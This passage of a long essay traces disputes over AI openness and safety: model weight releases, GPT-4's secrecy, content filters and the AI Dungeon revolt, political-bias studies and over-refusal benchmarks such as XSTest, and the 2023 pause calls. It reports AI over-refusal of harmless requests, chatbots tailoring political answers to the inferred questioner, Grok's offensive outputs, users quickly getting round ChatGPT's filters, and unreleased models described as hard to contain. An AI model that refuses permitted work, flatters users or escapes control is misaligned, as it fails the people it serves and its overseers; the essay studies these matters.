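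In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing, the amount Howard had estimated. OpenAI had been publishing larger versions in stages, and it released the full model in November. The Verge (2019) quoted OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far". No wave of machine-written propaganda followed the full release. Supporters of staged release could say that the nine months had given people time to prepare, but the simpler explanation is that OpenAI had overestimated the danger of this particular model. The episode made later warnings easier to dismiss.

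### EleutherAI

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and a good deal about its design. But it kept the weights private and sold access over the internet, which let it watch for abuse and make money. That July, Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord and set out to build an open equivalent. They released a large collection of training text called the Pile, then models of 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, 6 billion that June and 20 billion, about a ninth the size of GPT-3, in February 2022.

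EleutherAI used cypherpunk methods, but several of its members also took AI risk seriously and wrote on LessWrong. As a student in 2019, Leahy had made a copy of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it, but he decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Two years later he defended EleutherAI's releases on safety grounds. He argued that a smaller public model added little danger because companies already had larger ones and anyone with enough money could train one. But researchers outside the companies needed the weights to study how such systems work. EleutherAI later built Pythia for this kind of study, as a family of models with copies saved at many points during training. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia as fully open source because its makers released the data and code along with the weights.

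Leahy's argument holds only while public models are weaker than private ones and too weak to do great harm. He later founded an AI safety company and campaigned for strict limits on building more powerful systems. His two positions are consistent, but an ally who supports open weights on principle will disagree with him once the models become dangerous.

The volunteers also showed that copying models had become harder. An independent copy of GPT-2 appeared within six months, but BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, took two years and needed a French public supercomputer.

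### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a report of about a hundred pages that left out the model's size, design, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Sutskever told a reporter that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become the more pressing one later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so freely.

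OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but did not disclose how it was made, as Sutskever had foreseen in 2016. It had published that information for GPT-2, even while withholding the model itself. Researchers complained that without knowing GPT-4's training data, they could not tell where the model was likely to fail or whether the data included questions from the exams it was passing. OpenAI offered to give further details to selected outsiders who would advise it on how much to disclose.

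Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's secrecy protects the public or its revenue. People who already distrusted OpenAI could read the omissions in its report as proof that "safety" meant market share, while people worried about AI could welcome them for slowing OpenAI's rivals. Neither group could tell from the report whether the omissions did more to protect the public or OpenAI's revenue.

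### Power that concentrates and weights that cannot be recalled

The libertarian case against secrecy starts with its effect on customers. Someone who rents access to a model must accept the company's monitoring, rules and right to end the service, while someone who has the weights can keep running the same model whatever the company decides. Open weights give users the freedom to leave, which More said private groups with restrictive rules must allow.

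The state gets involved because a handful of companies are easy to supervise and pressure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that a voluntary White House framework covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones. Safety advocates call this a gap in the rules, but libertarians see it as a reason to publish weights, just as the cypherpunks published PGP before officials could stop them.

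*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) expects AI to help defenders of computer networks more than attackers. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it, while skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that such systems could fend off millions more attacks. Henry Papadatos, a safety advocate, called that overstated because hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

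Publishing weights spreads power less widely than publishing PGP did, because a home computer could run PGP, while the largest open-weight models need racks of specialised chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Open weights let many hosting companies compete to run a model, which protects customers from any one host but does not make each person independent of these companies.

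Not all opponents of heavy regulation want open-weight models to dominate. Dean Ball used to work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and now heads "strategic futures" at OpenAI. Krywko quotes his warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

The safety case is that nobody can take back a published model. If a company discovers that a model on its own servers helps people make weapons, it can block those requests or switch the model off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the company loses this power once it has published the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Even Saxe, who wants more open releases, grants that attackers can make open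 models more useful to themselves by removing their safety training.

When a model's danger is uncertain, a company has a reason to keep it private for now, because it can still publish the model later but can't undo a release. Libertarians can answer that waiting also has irreversible effects if the company uses that time to put itself beyond anyone's control.

The number of developers also matters. Suppose 20 developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging the danger and publishing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Careful companies can therefore accomplish little by restraint alone, so people who accept the safety case tend to favor rules that bind every developer. A libertarian who tolerates one company's secrecy may well object to such rules.

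### What evidence would settle it?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, has treated the warnings in this dispute as predictions that can be tested. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host in the effective altruism movement, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to have crossed the same capability threshold. More than a month later he saw little public evidence of harm, and wrote that a leak of Mythos would have been more or less fine.

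A rush of reports of critical flaws in widely used software followed, in what people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written at the end of the month, largely stood by its author's view. But Lambert admitted that he was nervous, and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

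The October reports show that people are finding flaws faster, but they don't settle whether weights should stay private, because defenders look for flaws too and closed models find them as well as open ones. Investigators would need to establish which models attackers had used and whether the attacks would have failed without them. The case for keeping weights private would be much stronger if attackers repeatedly did serious damage with downloaded models whose safeguards they had removed, and closed models would have refused to help. If models as capable as GLM-5.3 stayed public for a year or two without a rise in successful attacks, it would be hard to argue that releasing another model at that level would be catastrophic. The libertarian case would also be stronger if there were evidence that companies had used exclusive access to a strong model to crush competitors or serve a government's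 political ends.

This evidence would be of little use in judging a model that is dangerous in itself. Someone who thinks a superhuman AI might escape human control doesn't expect hacking statistics to give any warning, and would not be reassured by several quiet years with weaker models. That person would need evidence about whether researchers can reliably control their strongest systems.

### How large is the gap in late 2026?

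Secrecy can preserve a company's lead only until others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lead on 3 December by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so releases since 2024 do not show the gap steadily closing.

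The gap is wider in hacking, where the worry about open weights is most immediate. In October, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In the summer, the UK government's testers at AISI had put its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

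The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests probably make open models look closer than they are.

Alexander expected a careful developer like Dr. Good to spend years on testing. A lead of three to ten months would be far too short for that, so a company that relies on secrecy alone cannot expect to finish it before others have a similar model. In half a year, the company can warn software makers and help them repair their products, but even that requires speed. Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each before users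 had received the update.

These figures compare only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and the public gap is three months, its real lead is seven months.

### The models that stay inside

Companies may soon keep their best models from the public for much longer. In November, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* for the news site Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. People at the companies are debating whether to reserve future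 models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but neither company denied the substance of their claims.

A company that keeps its best AI for its own research resembles UberTool, the secretive firm Hanson imagined. In 2008 he doubted that such a plan could work, and at least two companies are now close rivals, which supports his view so far. But his remedy was for knowledge to leak and spread, which a policy of internal use is meant to prevent.

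Many safety advocates also dislike the policy, because a model can do harm even if it is not on sale, as Hugging Face discovered. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, or the company could lose control of it while using it. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some employees told her they feared that executives would put profit first, which outsiders can hardly check if they do not know which models exist.

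Safety advocates and libertarians can agree on reducing secrecy at AI companies. In October 2024, Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, wrote an article for Time with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. They disagreed about much of AI policy, but proposed that leading companies disclose what their unreleased models can do, what goals they train those models to have, and why they believe the models are safe. They also proposed that the law protect employees who report dangers. None of this would require companies to publish model weights. Bostrom had warned in 2016 that openness about source code and science could make the race between AI developers closer, but the proposed disclosures mostly concern safety and goals.

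Safety advocates and libertarians who agree on disclosure still disagree about what should happen after it. If a company reports that it has a model it cannot control, a safety advocate will usually want the company to stop using the model and stop training stronger ones. A libertarian is more likely to want rivals, customers and courts to respond, and to worry that officials who learn of the model will want it for themselves. Disclosure is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of More's principles, which leave a private company free to keep its secrets. Unless customers and investors can get the company to disclose the information, someone has to force it to.

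## How did limits on what AI may say become part of the quarrel?

Under More's principles, a company may limit what its products say, just as it may keep its research secret. Few people had reason to care about such limits before 2021, because few had used a capable language model. The players of a fantasy game were the first large group of customers to object.

### The revolt over AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which an AI continues the story from whatever the player types. Its maker, the Utah company Latitude, rented GPT-3 from OpenAI to write the stories. In early 2021 both companies found that some players were producing scenes of child sexual abuse, and OpenAI demanded immediate action. According to *OpenAI and Filters*, an apology Latitude published later, Latitude had to choose quickly between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and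 the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

Latitude built its own filter, which flagged many innocent stories. A press report in the AI Incident Database mentions players who could not write about an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Software banned some players automatically, and moderators reviewed private stories. Players also discovered that the AI had learned from unsuitable text, so it could write a forbidden scene unprompted and get the player banned. In May, about 100 fragments of players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor who was labelling text for OpenAI.

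Such errors are hard to avoid when a filter screens for something rare. Suppose one story in 10,000 breaks the rule, and a filter catches every such story but also flags 1% of the others. Out of a million stories, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so about 99% of the flagged stories would come from players who had done nothing wrong.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reprints a statement by Sam Altman about what OpenAI was willing to help produce, in which he said that content decisions are sometimes difficult, "but not this one". TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* quotes a player who asked how the filter would "actually protect any real person". The player was asking whether private fiction has a victim, so neither addressed the other's point.

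In August, Latitude stopped reading private stories and began using its own, slower models for requests that OpenAI's filter rejected. Some players had already left for NovelAI, a service that opened in June, ran on EleutherAI's open models and promised not to filter. They had the freedom to leave that More's principles required, because EleutherAI's volunteers had published a substitute for OpenAI's models.

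### Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI admitted users gradually from a waiting list and blocked sexual, violent and political images. On 22 August the London company Stability AI released a rival, Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download and run on a good home computer. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the people using the model were responsible for keeping their pictures ethical and legal.

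Within a month of Stable Diffusion's release, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, complained to the White House that people were using it to make pornography of real people. She asked officials to consider export controls, which the government had used against PGP. But Stability had already published the weights. In November it released a second version, after removing most nude pictures from the training data. Many users complained and kept using the first.

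DALL-E 2's filters offended artists and hobbyists, but Stable Diffusion showed what those filters had blocked. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such material, found offenders using downloadable image models to make more such images. Some showed real children, which answers the AI Dungeon player's question for at least part of the material.

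### ChatGPT and the "woke AI" complaint

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people soon encountered its refusals. Alex Epstein, who writes in defence of fossil fuels, asked it for a ten-paragraph argument for using more of them. It refused because the argument went "against scientific consensus". *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*, a post on the blog Chicago Boyz, reports that a later attempt got the same answer. Other users tried to catch it out with contrived scenarios. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, a news report of February 2023, describes conservatives' outrage that it would not use a racial slur even to prevent a hypothetical nuclear apocalypse.

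People also objected to ChatGPT's tone and the limits on what it could say. Why Evolution Is True's *ChatGPT is uber-woke* (2023) complained of "gratuitous moralizing". On OpenAI's own forum, participants in *ChatGPT's censor filters are absurd* wrote that science has always been controversial and that the filters would hold it back. An essay in UnHerd (2022) blamed explicit company policies for keeping the chatbot from stating politically inconvenient facts.

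OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. In a blog post that Fortune (2023) reported in February, it wrote that ChatGPT sometimes "refuses outputs that it shouldn't" and sometimes fails to refuse when it should. It promised to let users customise the chatbot's behaviour. Some of the most widely shared refusals soon disappeared. According to Brookings' *The politics of AI*, early in 2023 ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Donald Trump, and this difference had disappeared by May.

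Some critics blamed the filters on people who feared that AI would cause human extinction. *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT-4*, an essay from September 2023, compared the filters to a "willful lobotomy" and attributed them to OpenAI's fear for its reputation under attack from "AI doomers" and other pessimists. However, few of the people worried about extinction had asked for chatbots to refuse to write comedy.

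### How "AI safety" came to mean four things

The Singularity Institute's followers used "safe AI" to mean AI that would not destroy humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and other researchers, applied the phrase to ordinary accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it used the phrase to mean preventing deliberate misuse. Meanwhile, social media companies had "trust and safety" departments to remove abuse, and advertisers used "brand safety" to mean keeping their names away from offensive material. Companies that sold chatbots needed all of these kinds of safety at once. They remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

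Efforts to control powerful AI and efforts to limit what chatbots say shared techniques as well as vocabulary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned about powerful AI helped develop this method to give machines goals that are hard to write down. Companies then used it to discourage slurs, bomb-making instructions and embarrassing remarks. OpenAI announced, under the heading of safety, that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content. The accompanying report also described a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources.

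Limits on what AI could say made it easy to conclude that safety meant politeness. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 27, 2023* (2023), a thread on a forum that grew out of Scott Alexander's readership, one commenter wrote that the people in charge took "alignment" and "safety" to mean that AI "shouldn't say any naughty words". The commenter noted that OpenAI was connecting its models to the internet and to business software, after safety researchers had spent years debating whether anyone could keep an AI contained. In February 2024, a satirical chatbot called Goody-2 refused every request as potentially harmful. A Slashdot reader responded with the remedy that More preferred, which was to return a tool that does not work and sue if it does harm.

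Alexander thought the filters mattered for a different reason. In December 2022, on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, he pointed out that OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from producing certain statements and that users had obtained them within days. He worried that a leading company could not make its AI behave as intended, because the same failure in a far more powerful system might be fatal. The statements themselves did not bother him much. A commenter on the blog attributed part of the difficulty to companies training a model on more text than they can review and then trying to suppress some of what it has learned, which means something will always get through. On this view, content filters are practice for controlling stronger AI, and a person can find a particular refusal silly and still want the training to work.

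Yudkowsky tried to avoid the confusion by using new names. He had replaced "Friendly AI" with "AI alignment" in the 2010s, but companies also began to use "alignment" to mean training chatbots to be polite. By 2024, according to an article that Low (2024) reposted, the maker of a companion chatbot called the bot "neutrally aligned" because it had not undergone the elaborate tuning of large commercial models. Around 2022 Yudkowsky proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name too ugly for companies to want in their marketing. Some rationalist writers adopted it, but it never replaced "AI safety" among officials or journalists.

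Governments also changed their vocabulary. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The US government renamed its own safety institute in June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "censorship and regulations" had gone on too long in the name of national security. Unlike the British ministers, he linked safety testing to censorship, although his institute tested models for dangerous abilities and had no power to censor anyone.

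### Do chatbots lean left?

The researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT four political quizzes soon after its launch and reported in the magazine Reason that all four placed it on the left. For the Manhattan Institute's *The perils of political and demographic biases embedded in AI systems*, he gave it 15 tests, and 14 placed it on the left. He later gave eleven tests to 24 models, most of which came out left of centre, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). In *More human than human* (2023), Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues had ChatGPT answer a questionnaire as itself and then as a supporter of each American party, and found its own answers closest to the Democrat's.

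These tests force a model to choose among fixed answers, but users seldom ask questions that way. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* tested GPT-4 on the 62 questions used by Motoki and colleagues, and the model generally declined to give an opinion.

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post article, Schaul (2026) had models answer more than two dozen political questions in their own words, then sorted the answers by hand. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures for each model. GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Two products sold as alternatives to "woke" AI also leaned left overall. The figure was 40% for Grok 4.3, from Musk's company xAI, and 50% for Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab.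 Schaul limited each answer to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to give context.

Another test gave a different picture of Grok. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left.

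The result also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers with those of American survey respondents. On 500 divisive questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70 to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14 and 43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93% when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked what an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. They seem to treat the questioner as an academic and adjust their answers to match. The default lean is therefore real, but a conservative who mentions their politics may never see it.

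A model's lean on general questions doesn't reliably predict its position on particular laws either. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models agreed with the Swiss left on a questionnaire but with centrist parties on actual referendums. Two models voted no on 83 to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages, and most landed on the libertarian left, though their positions shifted considerably with the wording, language and answer format. "Libertarian" on such a test mainly means permissive about private conduct, so on that scale the models are closer to the extropians than the complaint about nannying suggests.

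OpenAI measures bias by asking ChatGPT five versions of a question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and checking whether its answers stay neutral. In October 2025, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed political bias. That estimate is compatible with Schaul's 80%, because most people ask about things like recipes, homework and computer code rather than politics. Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* adds that slanting a question changes it, so the five versions need not have the same fair answer.

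None of this shows that companies set out to promote the left. The training text may lean left, and so may the people who rate the models' answers. Rozado found that models without conversational training came out near the centre on average, which suggests that the lean comes from that training, but those models' answers were often too incoherent to trust. Individual cases offer better evidence of deliberate steering. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after its attempt to show a range of ethnic groups had produced images of black and Asian Nazi soldiers. In Schaul's test, Grok gave only the right-leaning side on transgender rights. The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's public position.

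### How often do they refuse harmless requests?

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as where to buy "a can of coke" or how to kill weeds. It also includes 200 unsafe questions, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

| Model | Safe questions refused outright | Safe questions refused in part |
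|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, as first released | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, later default | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, moderated | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, unmoderated | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The original Llama 2 refused to explain how to beat an enemy in a video game. Röttger and colleagues concluded that it reacted to alarming words without taking enough account of their context. The unmoderated Mistral model almost never refused safe requests, but it also complied with the most dangerous requests. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions and answered nearly all the safe ones, apart from some about the private details of fictional characters. The trade-off between caution and usefulness was therefore partly due to poor training, and better training could reduce it.

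*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the older tests as "close to saturated" on six newer models, which answer nearly everything in them. But some small models that people run on their own machines still refuse too often. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, asked four of these models to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs, and 69% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none in either case, so over-refusal depends heavily on how a developer trains the model. These results also show that downloading a model does not in itself free a user from its maker's restrictions.

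### The case for unfiltered models

In 2023, the programmer Eric Hartford published WizardLM-Uncensored, a version of an open model. In a blog post quoted in Hot Air's *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023), he wrote that the dispute was about "ownership and control". He argued that a program running on his computer should do what he wants, and that novelists need to write about crimes and researchers need to study them. Someone with two decades of experience in law and technology later complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Deplorable Nanny-AI / It will make u fail!*, that the "nanny-state" filters patronised experts. Kucherenko and colleagues' results suggest that such users have a real grievance.

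Hartford also argued for pluralism. He wrote that the popular chatbots reflected the outlook of one part of American society, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved their own model. He wanted developers to publish models without built-in values so that each group could add its own. This extends Sandberg's old preference for many kinds of beings over one design, and it avoids a national argument about neutrality and whose values a single universal chatbot should have.

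Removing a model's filters does not make it neutral, however. In the March 2023 thread, one commenter complained that an early open chatbot, which its makers had trained on ChatGPT's answers, "apes ChatGPT's politics". Gab tried to build a conservative model, but the result gave wholly left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as wholly right-leaning ones. Customers may not want partisan models. In the study on which Schaul based his test, 10,000 Americans rated chatbots' answers and preferred neutral ones even to those that matched their own party.

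The stronger reply is that some requests endanger people other than the user. More's principles let adults take risks with their own lives, and a reader who asks for a bleak novel or an offensive joke is doing only that. But someone who asks for help with a poison, or for a naked picture of a classmate, puts another person at risk. The victim did not choose the model and does not benefit from the user's freedom to choose a competing one. This reply justifies only restrictions aimed at such harms, so it does not justify most of the refusals that made ChatGPT notorious.

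### Governments enter on both sides

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful about facts and politically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also states that officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

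A libertarian can defend the order as a customer's right to choose a product. But developers usually train one model for many customers, so a condition on federal contracts can change the answers everyone else gets. Someone also has to decide which answers are neutral, and the order's examples of ideology all come from the left. Schaul notes that Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right. There is little sign of that so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics shifted in Washington.

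Grok had begun as a protest against filters. In early 2023 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted a report that Musk was recruiting a team to fight "woke AI", and xAI launched Grok that November. In May 2025 the chatbot brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, and within a week the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including xAI.

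A worse scandal followed at the end of December, when users of Musk's social network, X, found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and of some children, to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations.

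The European Union has since banned AI "nudification" apps, which make such pictures. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission (December 2026), in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The amendment that introduced the ban also delayed broader regulation, postponing the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The United States has also restricted this one kind of content. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

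OpenAI, meanwhile, was relaxing its own rules. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, began in 2024 with mostly cautious rules on sexual content. In February 2025 OpenAI allowed erotica and gore in suitable creative, scientific or historical contexts, and Slashdot reported that users noticed looser filters. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it rewrote the document around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover.

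This gives critics of lecturing chatbots much of what they wanted. But OpenAI still sets boundaries that users cannot change. A general value is also harder to check than a specific rule, so users may have more trouble showing that a refusal under the new document was a mistake.

### Did critics of filters go on to oppose development limits?

Some people who objected to political bias or censorship in AI also opposed restrictions on its development. Brian Chau wrote essays about political bias in ChatGPT in late 2022, and in 2024 he became head of Alliance for the Future, a lobbying group that Perry Metzger helped set up. The investor Marc Andreessen warned in December 2022 that pressure to censor AI would exceed anything social media had faced, and six months later he published a long essay against restricting AI development.

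The March 2023 thread shows how a person could move from one position to the other. The commenter who mocked the concern with naughty words compared AI to the printing press, with church officials trying to design presses that could not print heresy. The commenter wrote that powerful people wanted exclusive control "in the name of 'safety'", and preferred a tiny chance of extinction to "some horrible despotism". Someone who reasons this way treats a chatbot's refusal as an example of what its makers would do with more power. The refusal may be some evidence of the makers' character, but it has no bearing on whether a superhuman AI could escape control.

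Some people who objected to filters still supported limits on AI development. Musk and Mostaque signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause, weeks after reports that Musk was recruiting people to counter "woke AI". Critics suspected that Musk wanted time to catch up with OpenAI, though in 2024 he backed a California bill to impose safety duties on developers, including his own company. Connor Leahy, who had helped EleutherAI publish models that NovelAI's customers used without filters, also signed the letter.

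John Clark's posts to the extropian list show the opposite order, with his opposition to restrictions coming before an AI's refusal. In 2000 he dismissed Bill Joy's call for relinquishment as standard Luddite stuff. In *Anthropic wants governments to regulate AI to avoid catastrophe 18 months*, Clark (2024) described himself as "EXTREMELY skeptical" that regulation could work. In January 2026, in *Drexler's Nanotechnology and Quantum Computers*, Clark (2026) reported his surprise that Claude's safety filters had stopped a conversation about molecular machines. He took the question to Gemini, which answered it. The refusal cannot have caused his opposition, which he had expressed a quarter of a century earlier.

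These cases show that the two complaints often went together and that some people used one to argue for the other. They are poor evidence that filters changed many minds. The people who wrote about the subject already felt strongly, and many of them used pseudonyms, so their earlier views are hard to trace. The writer who opened the March 2023 thread disliked ChatGPT's "sanctimonious" personality and also wanted as many competing superhuman AIs as possible, out of fear that one authority would control everything. That fear is enough to explain both opinions. To tell whether filters changed minds by themselves, a researcher would need to find people who trusted regulators before ChatGPT refused them something and who changed their minds afterwards.

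## What did the 2023 calls for a pause set off?

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, many people who feared powerful AI publicly called for a halt to its development. Max More had argued against a halt in 2000, when no government was close to imposing one, and for years afterwards even Yudkowsky showed no sign of wanting governments to try. The 2023 calls made limits on AI development a practical question for politicians. They also drew attention to effective accelerationism (e/acc), which had begun on Twitter ten months earlier as a movement to speed up AI development.

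### Six months or indefinitely

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators and official tracking of large stocks of computing power. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no major company paused.

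The letter placed the burden of proof on developers, calling for powerful systems to be built "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". This is close to the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, which More wrote his own principle to replace. The letter listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of human control, so a reader who already thought "safety" meant policing speech could find some support for that view.

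Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He guessed that making such an AI safe could take thirty years or more, and he thought nobody had a plan that would work if given six more months. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

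### Why enforcement divided them

In 2000 Yudkowsky had thought control over all matter was too much power for any group of humans. A ban on large training runs is far narrower than the Sysop's control, but he was now asking governments to enforce it everywhere, including in countries that had never agreed to it. In notes he added over the next two days, he called this a last resort and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options. He did not expect governments to adopt the ban.

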